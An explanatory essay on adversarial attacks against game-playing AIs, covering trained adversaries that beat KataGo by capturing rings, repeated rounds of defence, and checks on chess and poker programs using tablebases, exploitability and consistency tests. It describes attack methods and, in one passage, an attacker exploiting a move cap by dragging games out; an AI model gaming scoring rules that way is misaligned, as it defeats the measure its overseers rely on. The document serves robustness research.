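Go programs had known weaknesses before 2022, and Wang and colleagues list several. The best known is the ladder, one of the first tactics a beginner learns. One player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends to escape, the first threatens again, and the chase runs diagonally across the board. It ends when the fleeing stones hit the edge and die, or meet a friendly stone and escape. A person can follow a ladder easily because each side has only one sensible move at a time. But the result may depend on a stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves away, and programs often got it wrong even with thousands of visits. Wu solved this for KataGo by writing ordinary code that works out ladders and feeds the answer to the network.

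Programs also sometimes failed to notice that they could capture a very large group, or lose one, on the next move. Wu added another routine that supplies liberty counts, though it didn't protect KataGo from the ring attack. He also added a large collection of variations of the Flying Dagger, an opening that requires several unusual moves, to the training. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black wins simply by connecting two of its groups whenever White threatens to cut them apart. KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of the games as Black, because a single lapse in a long sequence is enough to lose.

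All of Wu's repairs began with someone noticing the problem. Some people in computer Go may also have seen programs misjudge rings, since Wang and colleagues include this in their list, though they say they learned of the weakness only after training the adversary. But nobody had known that a player could produce such rings in game after game, without memorising any exact sequence, and beat deep search. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues still found winning ring attacks after KataGo had trained on the earlier ones.

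### Whether "superhuman" is still the right word

Wang and colleagues changed their description of KataGo as the attack improved. Their 2022 workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a win rate above 80% when KataGo used enough search to be "near-superhuman". The final paper has "superhuman" in its title. In the post that Wu commented on, the author argued instead that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong humans were now beating the strongest ones.

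One commenter called this misleading because a program trained much like KataGo, with 7% to 14% as much training, had found the strategy and people had only carried it out. The post's author answered that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that if a player beat Magnus Carlsen with a computer's refutation of an opening he likes, nobody would say that the computer won. The commenter replied that millions of practice games against an exact copy of Carlsen would be different, and that at some point the credit no longer belongs to the player.

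The post's author had a better argument, based on what Pelrine needed to learn. Pelrine couldn't have memorised a winning reply to everything KataGo might do. He learned a general plan, then adapted it to programs and handicaps that the adversary had never faced, as a student does with a teacher's advice. The author also doubted that any comparable trick would let an otherwise weak player beat Carlsen repeatedly. That seems right, but part of the reason is that Carlsen would change his play after the first loss or two, whereas a released version of KataGo will keep making the same mistake.

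Both developers have since qualified the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave says that his team now writes "typically superhuman", and Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Their wording fits the evidence better than calling KataGo superhuman without qualification or denying that it is. KataGo plays ordinary Go as well as it did before the adversary appeared, and a player reviewing a normal game can still rely on it nearly all the time. The post's title is true only of games against an opponent who knows KataGo's weakness, which by 2023 anyone could learn from the published game records.

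## Attempts to repair the Go programs

David Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had shown that a weak program could beat it by capturing large rings of stones. He wrote out positions modelled on the attacker's games and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them instead of from an empty board. KataGo played both sides to the end as usual, and the games went into its training data like any others.

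Starting self-play games with a ring already partly surrounded exposes an error that ordinary self-play had not revealed. The capture is then near enough for the search to find, and the final score corrects the value network. Wu already used the same method for the Flying Dagger opening and other rare cases, and about 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from unusual positions. When Go players online came up with other ring shapes, he added those too, and the share of ring games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

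The original attacker eventually stopped winning, but its win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had been training on ring positions for five months. The retrained attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. This took about 1,150 more GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor of a standard type), compared with nearly 26,000 for KataGo's own training.

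### Three tests of a repair

A program that stops losing to one attacker may still lose to the next, so its score against the old attacker is weak evidence that the weakness has gone. Tom Tseng and several members of the original team wrote a longer study of defences, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (revised January 2025), which proposes three tests.

The first definition compares the program with people. A program is human-robust if there is no point in its games at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and consistently, deliberately do much better. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, but the person gets no hint of what is coming. The word "deliberately" rules out lucky habits. For example, some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but can accidentally spoil a ring attack, because the attacker needs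 those stones later. Beginners lose this protection when they learn to play better.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program $\pi$ and a tolerated win rate $p$,

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\text{training cost of } \pi_{\text{adv}} : \pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\}$$

where the attacker $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. At $p=0.5$, this is the price of an attacker that wins at least half its games. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so an experiment gives only an upper bound. If one attacker succeeds after 9% of the computation that went into the program, the program's relative robustness is at most 9%. It can't exceed 100% even for a perfect program, since anyone who spends as much can train an equal and win half the games.

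The third test, inference-compute robustness, measures how fast a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how fast the same program improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps less against the attacker than against the copy, the program is bad at using more search to correct the mistake the attacker exploits.

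Every program in the study failed the first test. An amateur who took over in time would defeat a ring attack by capturing the attacker's small group, which is trapped inside the ring with few liberties.

### Gifts and bigger rings

The first targets were KataGo's own networks from December 2023 and May 2024. KataGo's training had included the ring positions for a year by the first date and 17 months by the second.

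One attacker beat the December network without capturing rings. It won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits per move, though the network surpasses the best humans at about 64. To encourage new strategies, the team had started training this attacker from an early version of the original one that had not yet learned to capture rings.

The trick depends on the rule against repeating a position. Next to an attacker's group that would otherwise die, KataGo adds a second stone to one of its own, which lets the attacker capture both with a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but the rule forbids this because it would restore the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone. The attacker then plays another move in the same place and makes a second eye, so the group lives. Sacrificing the two stones would gain KataGo nothing even if it could recapture,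 and its network's input marks every point that the repetition rule forbids.

The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm, and did so several more times. After move 263 the attacker had one eye at the top of the board, and KataGo's offer at move 344 let the attacker make a second. KataGo still seemed to be ahead until it did the same thing on the left at move 366.

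The gift attack is narrow. Its success rate falls quickly above about 1,024 visits, and it never won a game against the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had first attacked, even when that network used only four visits. When the team told Wu about the attack, he checked older networks and found that they misjudged the resulting positions too, so he thinks the weakness is old and that the attacker had only specialised in steering the December 2023 network into it. Pelrine could reproduce the attack only against KataGo at one visit, and failed several times at 256 and 512. The team guesses that the attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to choose the gift but not enough to find out what follows, and that a person can't balance the rest of the board finely enough to make this happen.

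This attacker also found a weakness in the training set-up. The team had capped games at 900 moves and scored unfinished games by the position at that point. The attacker learned to drag games out to the cap with long ko fights, in which the players capture back and forth. Tseng and colleagues worried that it might be winning from positions it would have lost if play had continued. When they counted such games as losses, the share of games reaching the cap fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero only after they made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest possible defeat.

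Ring attacks also still worked. Another attacker, trained step by step against each new KataGo network as it came out, won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attacker and the gift attacker to KataGo's training. Against the May network, the ring attacker won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero. The team then trained a third attacker against the May network. It made a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The team stopped training it while its win rate was still rising, because training against such deep search took much more computation.

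Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with both kinds of ring. The first kind took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He succeeded when the move that made the ring impossible to save also threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones, so it looked like a normal move. KataGo misplayed the same position even at 4,096 visits. The larger ring was much easier for him to copy, and he won on his third try against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

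### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method needs a person who knows what the dangerous positions look like. Tseng and colleagues tried a version that needs no knowledge of Go. They began with the unrepaired KataGo of 2022 and the original ring attacker, and alternated two steps:

1. Train the defender on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and 82% against itself. In trial runs, a smaller share of self-play often cost a lot of ordinary strength, and a much larger share slowed the defence down.
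2. Freeze the new defender and train the attacker against it, beginning at very few visits and doubling them whenever the attacker wins often enough.

Researchers trained a defender against a new attacker nine times. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too, since the old games were still in its training data. But it rarely won every game, although the attackers play so badly that any competent amateur could beat them.

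The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The paper puts the attacker's training compute at 26% of the defender's. That comparison counts all training from the start on both sides, including KataGo's original training and the training of all the attackers the defender had practised on. The last attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, under 4% of the defender's total but about twelve times the compute used in the last round of defence.

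All nine attackers used rings, in slightly different forms. Some put a very large group inside the ring, others put a tiny one there, and some arranged ko fights within it. One group of attackers let KataGo invade their territory and build the ring around stones at its edge. To a person these are the same attack, and anyone who knows how to stop one can stop the rest, but the defenders had to learn each form almost separately.

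In rounds five, six and eight, the attacker got stuck and seldom won against a defender using 16 or more visits. A team that stopped after round eight could easily have announced that the program was repaired. Then the ninth attacker beat every earlier defender as well, even at 4,096 visits. Those defenders had almost certainly been vulnerable all along, and the earlier attackers had failed to find the weakness. An attacker's progress is also hard to predict from its training curve. The original attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

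The team trained two more attackers against the final defender, to imitate an outsider who had never seen the intermediate ones. The first got the defender to build its rings out of bamboo joints, a standard connection made of two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other. The attacker left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatened to split a joint. The defender made the textbook reply, connecting the stones, but this took away a liberty the ring couldn't spare, and the defender lost the whole ring on the next move. Capturing any of the exposed stones would have saved it. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits. The second, which oddly passes on its first few moves, won 91%. Neither won more than 5% at 4,096 visits.

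The hardened program was still far above human level, but at 4,096 visits it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the KataGo the team started from. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used that many visits, a better score than that of the ninth attacker, which used only 600. Wu would probably not accept that loss of strength, since most people use KataGo to study ordinary games, but the team accepted it because robustness was their priority.

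### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer worked mainly on a point and its neighbours. Wu had suggested that this design led the network to count a ring's liberties more than once. If so, a network that could connect distant points directly might not have the problem.

Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. It divides the board into patches of two points by two, and in every layer each patch can draw on every other patch, however far away. The rest of the method stayed close to KataGo's. The program learned by playing itself, with a network of four layers, then eight, then 16. The final version took 563 GPU-days to train, a small fraction of what KataGo took. It was weaker than a convolutional program with the same amount of search. Its estimated rating was 3,863 Elo at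 32,768 visits, just below the highest any human had held, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits.

Three games against professionals support that estimate but don't prove it. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and split two fast games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. Li won his first game by playing the Flying Dagger, which the program handled badly, and agreed to avoid it in the second. According to *Vision transformer*, another page from the same project, the second game was long and close, and Li was at times level or ahead before the program won at the end.

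The transformer handled rings no better than the others did. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. It also did very well against a convolutional program that the team had trained for comparison, so it wasn't relying on a weakness specific to transformers. Pelrine found this attack the easiest to carry out by hand.

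A position on an 11-by-11 board shows the error directly. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White an average chance of 79.9%. When the team swapped one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which is right. (At 2,048 visits the program judged the first position correctly too.)

### Why the rings are so hard to learn

The transformer's losses are evidence that convolution wasn't the cause. The rest of Wu's explanation could still be right, because a transformer might also learn a rule that works on ordinary groups and fails on rings, and the single swapped stone suggests that it did. KataGo's network wasn't purely local either. Wu said on the podcast All Things Go, in a conversation Go Magic adapted as *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, that one of his first improvements was to let a layer gather information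 from the whole board.

In the same interview Wu describes the faulty rule in terms of eyes instead of counting liberties, and both accounts may be true. An eye that the opponent can break up doesn't keep a group alive, so players use a rough test for whether an eye is real. If the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonally next to the eye, it counts as false. This usually works, but when a group loops back on itself, two eyes that both fail the test can still keep it alive, a shape that Go players call a two-headed dragon. People also get this wrong at first but learn it quickly once someone explains it. Wu says that people aren't entirely sure why networks make the mistake.

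A transformer with 16 layers might be too shallow to follow a ring all the way round, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would cope. But they argue that if depth were the only problem, the transformer should do better on smaller boards, where there is less distance to cover, and it still lost badly on 13-by-13 boards.

The remaining possible cause is the training. Every program that fell to a ring attack had learned by playing against itself, or probably had in the case of the two commercial programs. If a program's only opponent misjudges a position in the same way, their games cannot reveal the mistake. The team's records fit this explanation. In both the transformer and the convolutional program trained for comparison, vulnerability to the original attacker appeared early and grew as the program got stronger. The Flying Dagger is a second example, though from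 only one game. Without Wu's hand-made positions, the transformer misplayed it as early versions of KataGo had, despite its different network.

Self-play explains why a program would never discover that rings are dangerous, but not why it still misjudges them after thousands of examples. KataGo had trained on ring positions for 17 months when the large-ring attacker beat it. Wu attributes this to the number of possible cases. The result of a capturing race depends on how many liberties each group has, which of them the groups share, how big the eyes are, whether there is a ko, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. A person learns the principle from a few examples and applies it to all of these, whereas a network seems to need examples of most combinations. If he is right, training on hand-made positions will keep fixing the cases people know about and leave others unfixed.

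Nobody has run the experiment that would separate a fault of self-play from a fault of neural networks in general. It would involve training a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents, or with a method that looks for unexploitable play directly. Tseng and colleagues mention several such methods, including the one behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. If a Go program trained in one of these ways still misjudged rings, the problem would have a more basic cause than the choice of opponent. Self-play is the most likely contributor that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

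### What the repairs achieved

The table gives each new attacker's win rate at three levels of search. The last column counts only the training added to the network the attacker started from. Dashes mark settings without an exact published figure.

| Attacker | Program attacked | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Added GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, Dec. 2023 | 91% | – | – | about 1,700 |
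| Step-by-step ring | KataGo, Dec. 2023 | – | 65% | 27% | 1,098 |
| Large ring | KataGo, May 2024 | – | 75% | 56% | 293 |
| Ninth round | Hardened KataGo | – | 59% | 42% | 1,005 |
| Bamboo joints | Hardened KataGo | 81% | 4% | – | about 1,240 |
| Opening passes | Hardened KataGo | 91% | 5% | – | 211 |
| Retrained ring | Transformer | – | – | 78% | 409 |

The defences reduced the damage at deep search, where the original attacker had won 72% of games against the unrepaired KataGo even at 10 million visits. They also made the bamboo and passing attacks nearly useless there. By the third test, the hardened KataGo is therefore robust against those two attackers but still fails against the ninth attacker. The repairs helped very little at low search. The bamboo attacker was winning 60% of games at 256 visits after only 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to learn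 to beat the unrepaired KataGo.

Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. The project's summary, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls this the one positive sign. If a defender can learn to defend against any particular attack within days, training it on a large enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness for good, and the main difficulty is producing them. The team suggests looking for faster ways to train varied attackers, or letting the defender keep learning while it is under attack.

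It is less clear that each new attack takes more compute than the last. The large-ring attacker needed 293 GPU-days, while its predecessor had needed 1,098 against a network with less ring training. The team guesses that the predecessor's training schedule was slow and that it had settled by chance on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve. With so much luck involved, the compute used for one successful attack is a poor guide to how much the next will need.

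The change is clearer for human attackers. Early in 2023, Pelrine beat a KataGo-based program almost every time. Against the repaired networks, he needed several tries for a single win, and building the ring step by step required a carefully prepared double threat.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network targeted in published attacks dates from May 2024. That month the project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because they would have had to rework their software to run it.

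Go Magic adapted an undated podcast conversation in which the host places the original attack "a year or two ago". In it, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He also says the problem is "still unsolved" as a research question, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on rings.

KataGo has changed a good deal since then. The release notes for version 1.16.5, from May 2026, announce experimental support for training transformers and don't mention rings. That summer the project released a transformer network for general use. The Go review service AI Sensei switched to it within about a week, and its *Transformers are here* reports stronger analysis at the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. By August the study program KaTrain included KataGo 1.18.1.

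As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of these transformer networks against a trained ring attacker. The earlier transformer's losses give no reason to expect the new design to fix the weakness by itself. But that program was small, had little training and had not been trained on hand-made ring positions, so its 78% loss rate is not a good estimate of how often the new KataGo would lose. AI Sensei's report of fewer misreadings concerns ordinary games, where large rings hardly ever appear, so KataGo could have improved in those games and still lose to the next attacker. Settling the question would require training a new attacker against the new network, which past figures suggest might take anywhere from a few hundred to a couple of thousand GPU-days.

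## Chess and poker programs checked without a stronger judge

Training an attacker takes hundreds of GPU-days and can still miss a weakness. Chess and poker allow other checks that don't need a player stronger than the program. In chess positions with few pieces, a computer can prove the correct result and check a program's moves against it. In small forms of poker, a computer can calculate how much a perfectly adapted opponent would win against the program. In a game of any size, a tester can give a program the same position in two forms and see whether its evaluations agree.

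### Working backwards from checkmate

A computer builds an endgame tablebase by retrograde analysis, which means starting at the end of the game. It lists every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, with each side to move, and then works through four steps:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
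3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions still unmarked are draws.

Suppose White's king is on b6 and Black's lone king is on a8. A white rook on c8 gives checkmate, so if the rook is on c1 and it is White's turn, White wins in one move. Now suppose Black's king is on b8, the rook is still on c1, and it is Black's turn. White controls every neighbouring square except a8, so the king has to go there, and White then wins in one move.

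Captures and pawn promotions lead into other tablebases, so the computer must build those first. According to *Learning to Play*, researchers have used retrograde analysis to solve whole games, including checkers and nine men's morris. Chess is far too large for that because it starts with 32 pieces and each extra piece multiplies the number of positions. Deep Blue had tablebases for five pieces and some for six. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free set for seven pieces, counting the kings, as revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

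The correct line in a tablebase sometimes consists of moves that look artificial even to experts. A grandmaster may not understand why such a move is best, but can't reasonably dispute it.

### Leela and Stockfish against the tablebases

Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta has used tablebases to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Haque, Wei and Müller (*On the Road to Perfection?*, 2022) ran Leela on every three-piece and four-piece position in which a bad move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

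They compared an early network, saved after 60 training updates, with the strongest network available in May 2021. The six four-piece endings they tested contain 20.6 million positions. Added up across all six, the share of positions in which Leela made a mistake was:

| Network | No search | 400 visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

In three-piece endings, the strong Leela network with 400 visits made no mistakes. In four-piece endings it made 714, or about one in 29,000 positions, and more than half of them came with a king and a pawn on each side. Leela plays whole games at a superhuman level with 400 visits, but it still sometimes misplays a won position with four pieces on the board.

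The mistakes were most common in rare kinds of position. Haque and colleagues sorted the queen-against-rook positions by the number of moves to checkmate, and the network without search did worst at the move counts with the fewest positions. Draws make up only 3.4% of the positions in this ending, and without search the strong network misplayed 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the wins.

More search usually helped Leela, but some errors persisted even in long searches. In one position, two king moves win and a third only draws. The value network rated the position after the drawing move at 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, higher than after either winning move. Leela kept choosing the drawing move until about 12,000 visits, so checks at 400, 800 and 1,600 visits would all have given the same wrong answer. In another position, the network alone preferred the winning pawn move, but searches of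 up to 1,600 visits switched to a king move that draws.

Under this count, a program that keeps a won position won on every move makes no mistakes, even if it never makes progress. In a real game, the opponent could claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Haque and colleagues left that question for later work.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added five-piece endings and a second program, Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search, as Deep Blue did, but evaluates positions with a small neural network. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Some of the errors were crude. In the ending of king, queen and rook against king and pawn, 87% of the Stockfish network's mistakes in winning positions came when White was already attacking the pawn, which a human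 player would normally just take.

When Stockfish and Leela each searched 400 positions per move, both improved greatly, and Leela stayed ahead in the four sets of positions that Sadmine and colleagues retested. The equal limit favours Leela. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that Stockfish needs about 81,000 positions per move to match Leela at 400, because Stockfish's network is much faster and less precise. Sadmine and colleagues tested one component of Stockfish, and a person who runs the program normally would see far fewer of these mistakes.

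Tablebases stop at seven pieces, and most of a chess game is played with many more. A forced checkmate also proves that a position is won, even on a crowded board, and anyone who knows the rules can verify the solution by playing through it. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle in which Leela failed to find a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions. The policy network gave the winning first move, a check on f6, a probability of 7.4%, and gave a capture on e3 15.8%. The search then spent 92.5% of its effort on the capture. The winning line also gives up a bishop when the attacker is already behind in material, so the evaluation doesn't improve until the search reaches the checkmate.

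### Blocked positions

People can sometimes prove a result on a crowded board by noticing that most of the pieces can't move. In chess, a fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break into.

In March 2017 an institute founded by the mathematician Roger Penrose published a position that it hoped people could solve and computers could not. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, an overwhelming advantage. But the queen, the rooks and Black's king are stuck behind pawns that can't advance, and all three bishops move on dark squares. As long as White keeps the king on light squares and captures nothing, Black can't make progress. A poster in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* pointed out that this leaves three bishops against a king, for which a computer can build a tablebase in a tenth of a second. The tablebase isn't needed,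 because bishops that all move on the same colour can never give checkmate.

Chess programs evaluated one blocked position as lost for White but still drew it, because the king moves that hold the draw are easy to find, according to ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess*. ChessBase thought another blocked position was a much better test. There, White is far behind and must give up a bishop with check, then lock the board with a series of pawn moves. Programs chose a different first move and lost.

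Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues collected 53 such positions in *Diversifying AI* (2023), including Penrose's position, variations on it and fortresses from endgame literature. They scored a loss as 0, a draw as 0.5 and a win as 1. A program passed if its evaluation after searching was within 0.25 of the correct value.

Stockfish 15 passed 57% of the positions with 20 minutes for each, and 42% with two minutes. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses, passed 58% with 20 minutes. A fully trained AlphaZero passed 45% even with 100 million visits. People composed or collected these positions to trick computers, so the figures measure how far a large search can get when the evaluation at the end of nearly every line is wrong, rather than how often the programs go wrong in ordinary games.

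The researchers then took a version of AlphaZero that had trained for less time and passed only 4% of the set. They started half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, much as Wu had started some of KataGo's games from ring positions. After this training, it passed 96%. When they held out 17 positions at random and trained it on the other 36, it passed 15 of the 17. But when they held out Penrose's position and all its variations instead, it passed only two of 17. KataGo's repairs also generalized poorly to positions unlike those it had trained on.

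These results also weaken the philosophical point that Penrose's institute hoped to make. Friedel (2017), in *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?*, had already found the experiment's logic unconvincing. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that nothing about the positions is beyond computation, and that AlphaZero fails on them because it hasn't met anything similar. But many people understand Penrose's chess position without having practised on similar ones.

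Newer programs still misjudge some fortresses. The Spectator Australia describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish evaluated its position against Leela as a practically certain win. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen to reach a blocked position that Stockfish's queen and rooks could not enter. Stockfish moved those pieces around for the next 32 moves. In March 2026 Peter Martan, posting in the forum thread *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement*, tried current versions of both programs on a composed position that White can draw. Both found the right first move immediately, but Stockfish didn't evaluate the game as drawn until he stepped forward to move 8 of the solution, and Leela didn't until move 10. Two positions are too few to show how often current programs make this mistake.

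In the 2025 game, a judge running both programs would have seen them disagree and known that something needed checking. Such disagreements may become less common, because the more Stockfish learns from Leela, the more likely the two are to make the same mistakes. The release notes for Stockfish 18, the 2026 version, describe training its network on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated.

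### Calculating the worst case in poker

A poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards, so a good strategy has to mix its actions at random. In heads-up hold'em, two players each get two private cards and share five public ones, with a round of betting before the first public cards and another each time new ones appear. Both players start with a forced bet, and the larger one, the big blind, is the unit for measuring results. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit a player may bet any number of chips.

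The exploitability of a fixed strategy $\sigma$ is

$$\varepsilon(\sigma)=\max_{\sigma'}\,u(\sigma',\sigma)$$

Here $u(\sigma',\sigma)$ is the average number of big blinds per hand that an opposing strategy $\sigma'$ wins when the players swap seats after each hand, so perfect play by both sides averages zero. The computer finds the maximum by working backwards, as it does for a tablebase. At the last decision, it calculates how likely the player using $\sigma$ is to hold each pair of cards, given the bets so far, and picks the most profitable action. It then uses that action's value to find the best action one decision earlier, and so on back to the start of the hand.

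Heads-up limit hold'em has about $10^{14}$ decision points, few enough for this calculation. Researchers could therefore measure whether a change brought a program closer to perfect play without needing opponents. In 2015 Bowling and co-authors announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved the game. Computing its strategy took more than 900 years of processor time, and the result fills 11 terabytes. They said "essentially" because Cepheus is still slightly exploitable, but by so little that nobody could detect it in a lifetime of play.

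That guarantee is stronger than any available for KataGo or Stockfish, because it covers opponents that nobody has thought of yet. But like the random player in the rock-paper-scissors club, Cepheus may earn less from weak players than a program that exploits their mistakes.

No-limit hold'em can have more than $10^{160}$ decision points, so nobody can calculate a program's exploitability. For years researchers compared no-limit programs only by having them play one another. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a method that takes little computation and gives a lower bound on exploitability.

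The method plays ordinary hands against the program, but can ask it how it would act with every possible pair of private cards. It uses this to update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Suppose, in an invented example, that the program holds a strong hand 20% of the time and bets with all of those, but with only a quarter of its weak hands. After a bet, the strong hands account for 0.2 and the weak ones for 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the two are equally likely. If the method's own cards beat every weak hand and lose to every strong one, its chance of winning is $w=0.5$. With a pot of $P$ chips and a cost of $c$ to stay in, calling is worth

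$$w\cdot P-(1-w)\cdot c$$

With 10 chips in the pot and a cost of 4, that comes to 3 chips. Folding is worth zero, so the method calls. It values each possible bet in a similar way, also accounting for the chance that the program will fold, and assumes no further betting.

This crude assumption makes the method weaker than a perfect opponent. But the method plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than the best possible reply would, and its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

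Lisý and Bowling first tested local best response on a player that always calls, whose exploitability is easy to calculate. The best reply waits until all the cards are out and bets everything whenever it is more likely to win than lose. That happens in half of all hands, and it wins three-quarters of those. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round, because it bet too early. When it could only call in the first two rounds, it won 49.

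They then tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. Local best response won between 3.3 and 5.1 big blinds per hand from them. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75, so by this measure each program loses at least four times as much to its worst opponent.

Results between the programs did not reveal this. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three in the 2016 competition. The third-placed program, Act1, was the least exploitable of those tested, although it had lost to second-placed Slumbot.

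Most of the weakness arose because the programs' designers, to make the calculation manageable, sorted similar hands into groups and had the program play every hand in a group alike. An opponent who knows exactly which cards are out can profit from the differences between hands in the same group. Local best response beat all four programs even when it could only fold or call.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that treated every hand separately but had learned only a few bet sizes. Restricted to those sizes, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to it. A full calculation for the restricted game showed that a perfect opponent would have won 0.09. On these results alone, the program would have seemed to pass the test. When they allowed 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

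The tests cover programs from 2013 to 2016. DeepStack and Libratus, the first programs to beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em, appeared in 2017 and relied less on fixed groups of hands. Their exact exploitability also cannot be calculated, so a tester can only give a lower bound.

### Answers that contradict one another

Fluri and colleagues proposed checking whether a program's answers contradict each other, which requires neither a proof nor an attacker. For example, a team's chance of winning a tournament can't be higher than its chance of surviving the first round. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the first round, at least one number is wrong, and this is clear before the tournament is played. Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to chess programs and to language models' forecasts and legal decisions.

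For a program $f$ and questions $x_1, x_2, \dots$, a consistency rule has the form

$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\;\Rightarrow\;Q\big(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots\big)$$

$P$ is a relation between the questions, such as "these two boards are mirror images", and a person can verify whether it holds. $Q$ is a relation that must then hold between the correct answers, such as "the two evaluations are equal". If $P$ holds but the program's answers don't satisfy $Q$, at least one of those answers is wrong.

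They tested four rules in chess:

- If a position has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation, since the player had no choice.
- If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or flipping the board makes no difference to the game.
- If White and Black swap positions, and the other player is now to move, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same.
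- If the program plays the move it recommends, the evaluation should barely change, because the evaluation already assumes best play.

The main test subject was Leela at 400 visits per move, which gives a position a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). For the second rule, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random positions without pawns. For the others they used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

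| Rule | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or flipped board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large failures are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120.

Suppose Leela evaluates a board at 0.6 for White, and the same board rotated by 180 degrees at −0.6. The two positions have the same true value, which is 1, 0 or −1. If White is winning, the second evaluation is off by 1.6. If White is losing, the first is. If the game is a draw, both are off by 0.6. In general, for two evaluations $a$ and $b$ of equivalent positions with true value $y$,

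$$|a-y|+|b-y|\;\ge\;|a-b|$$

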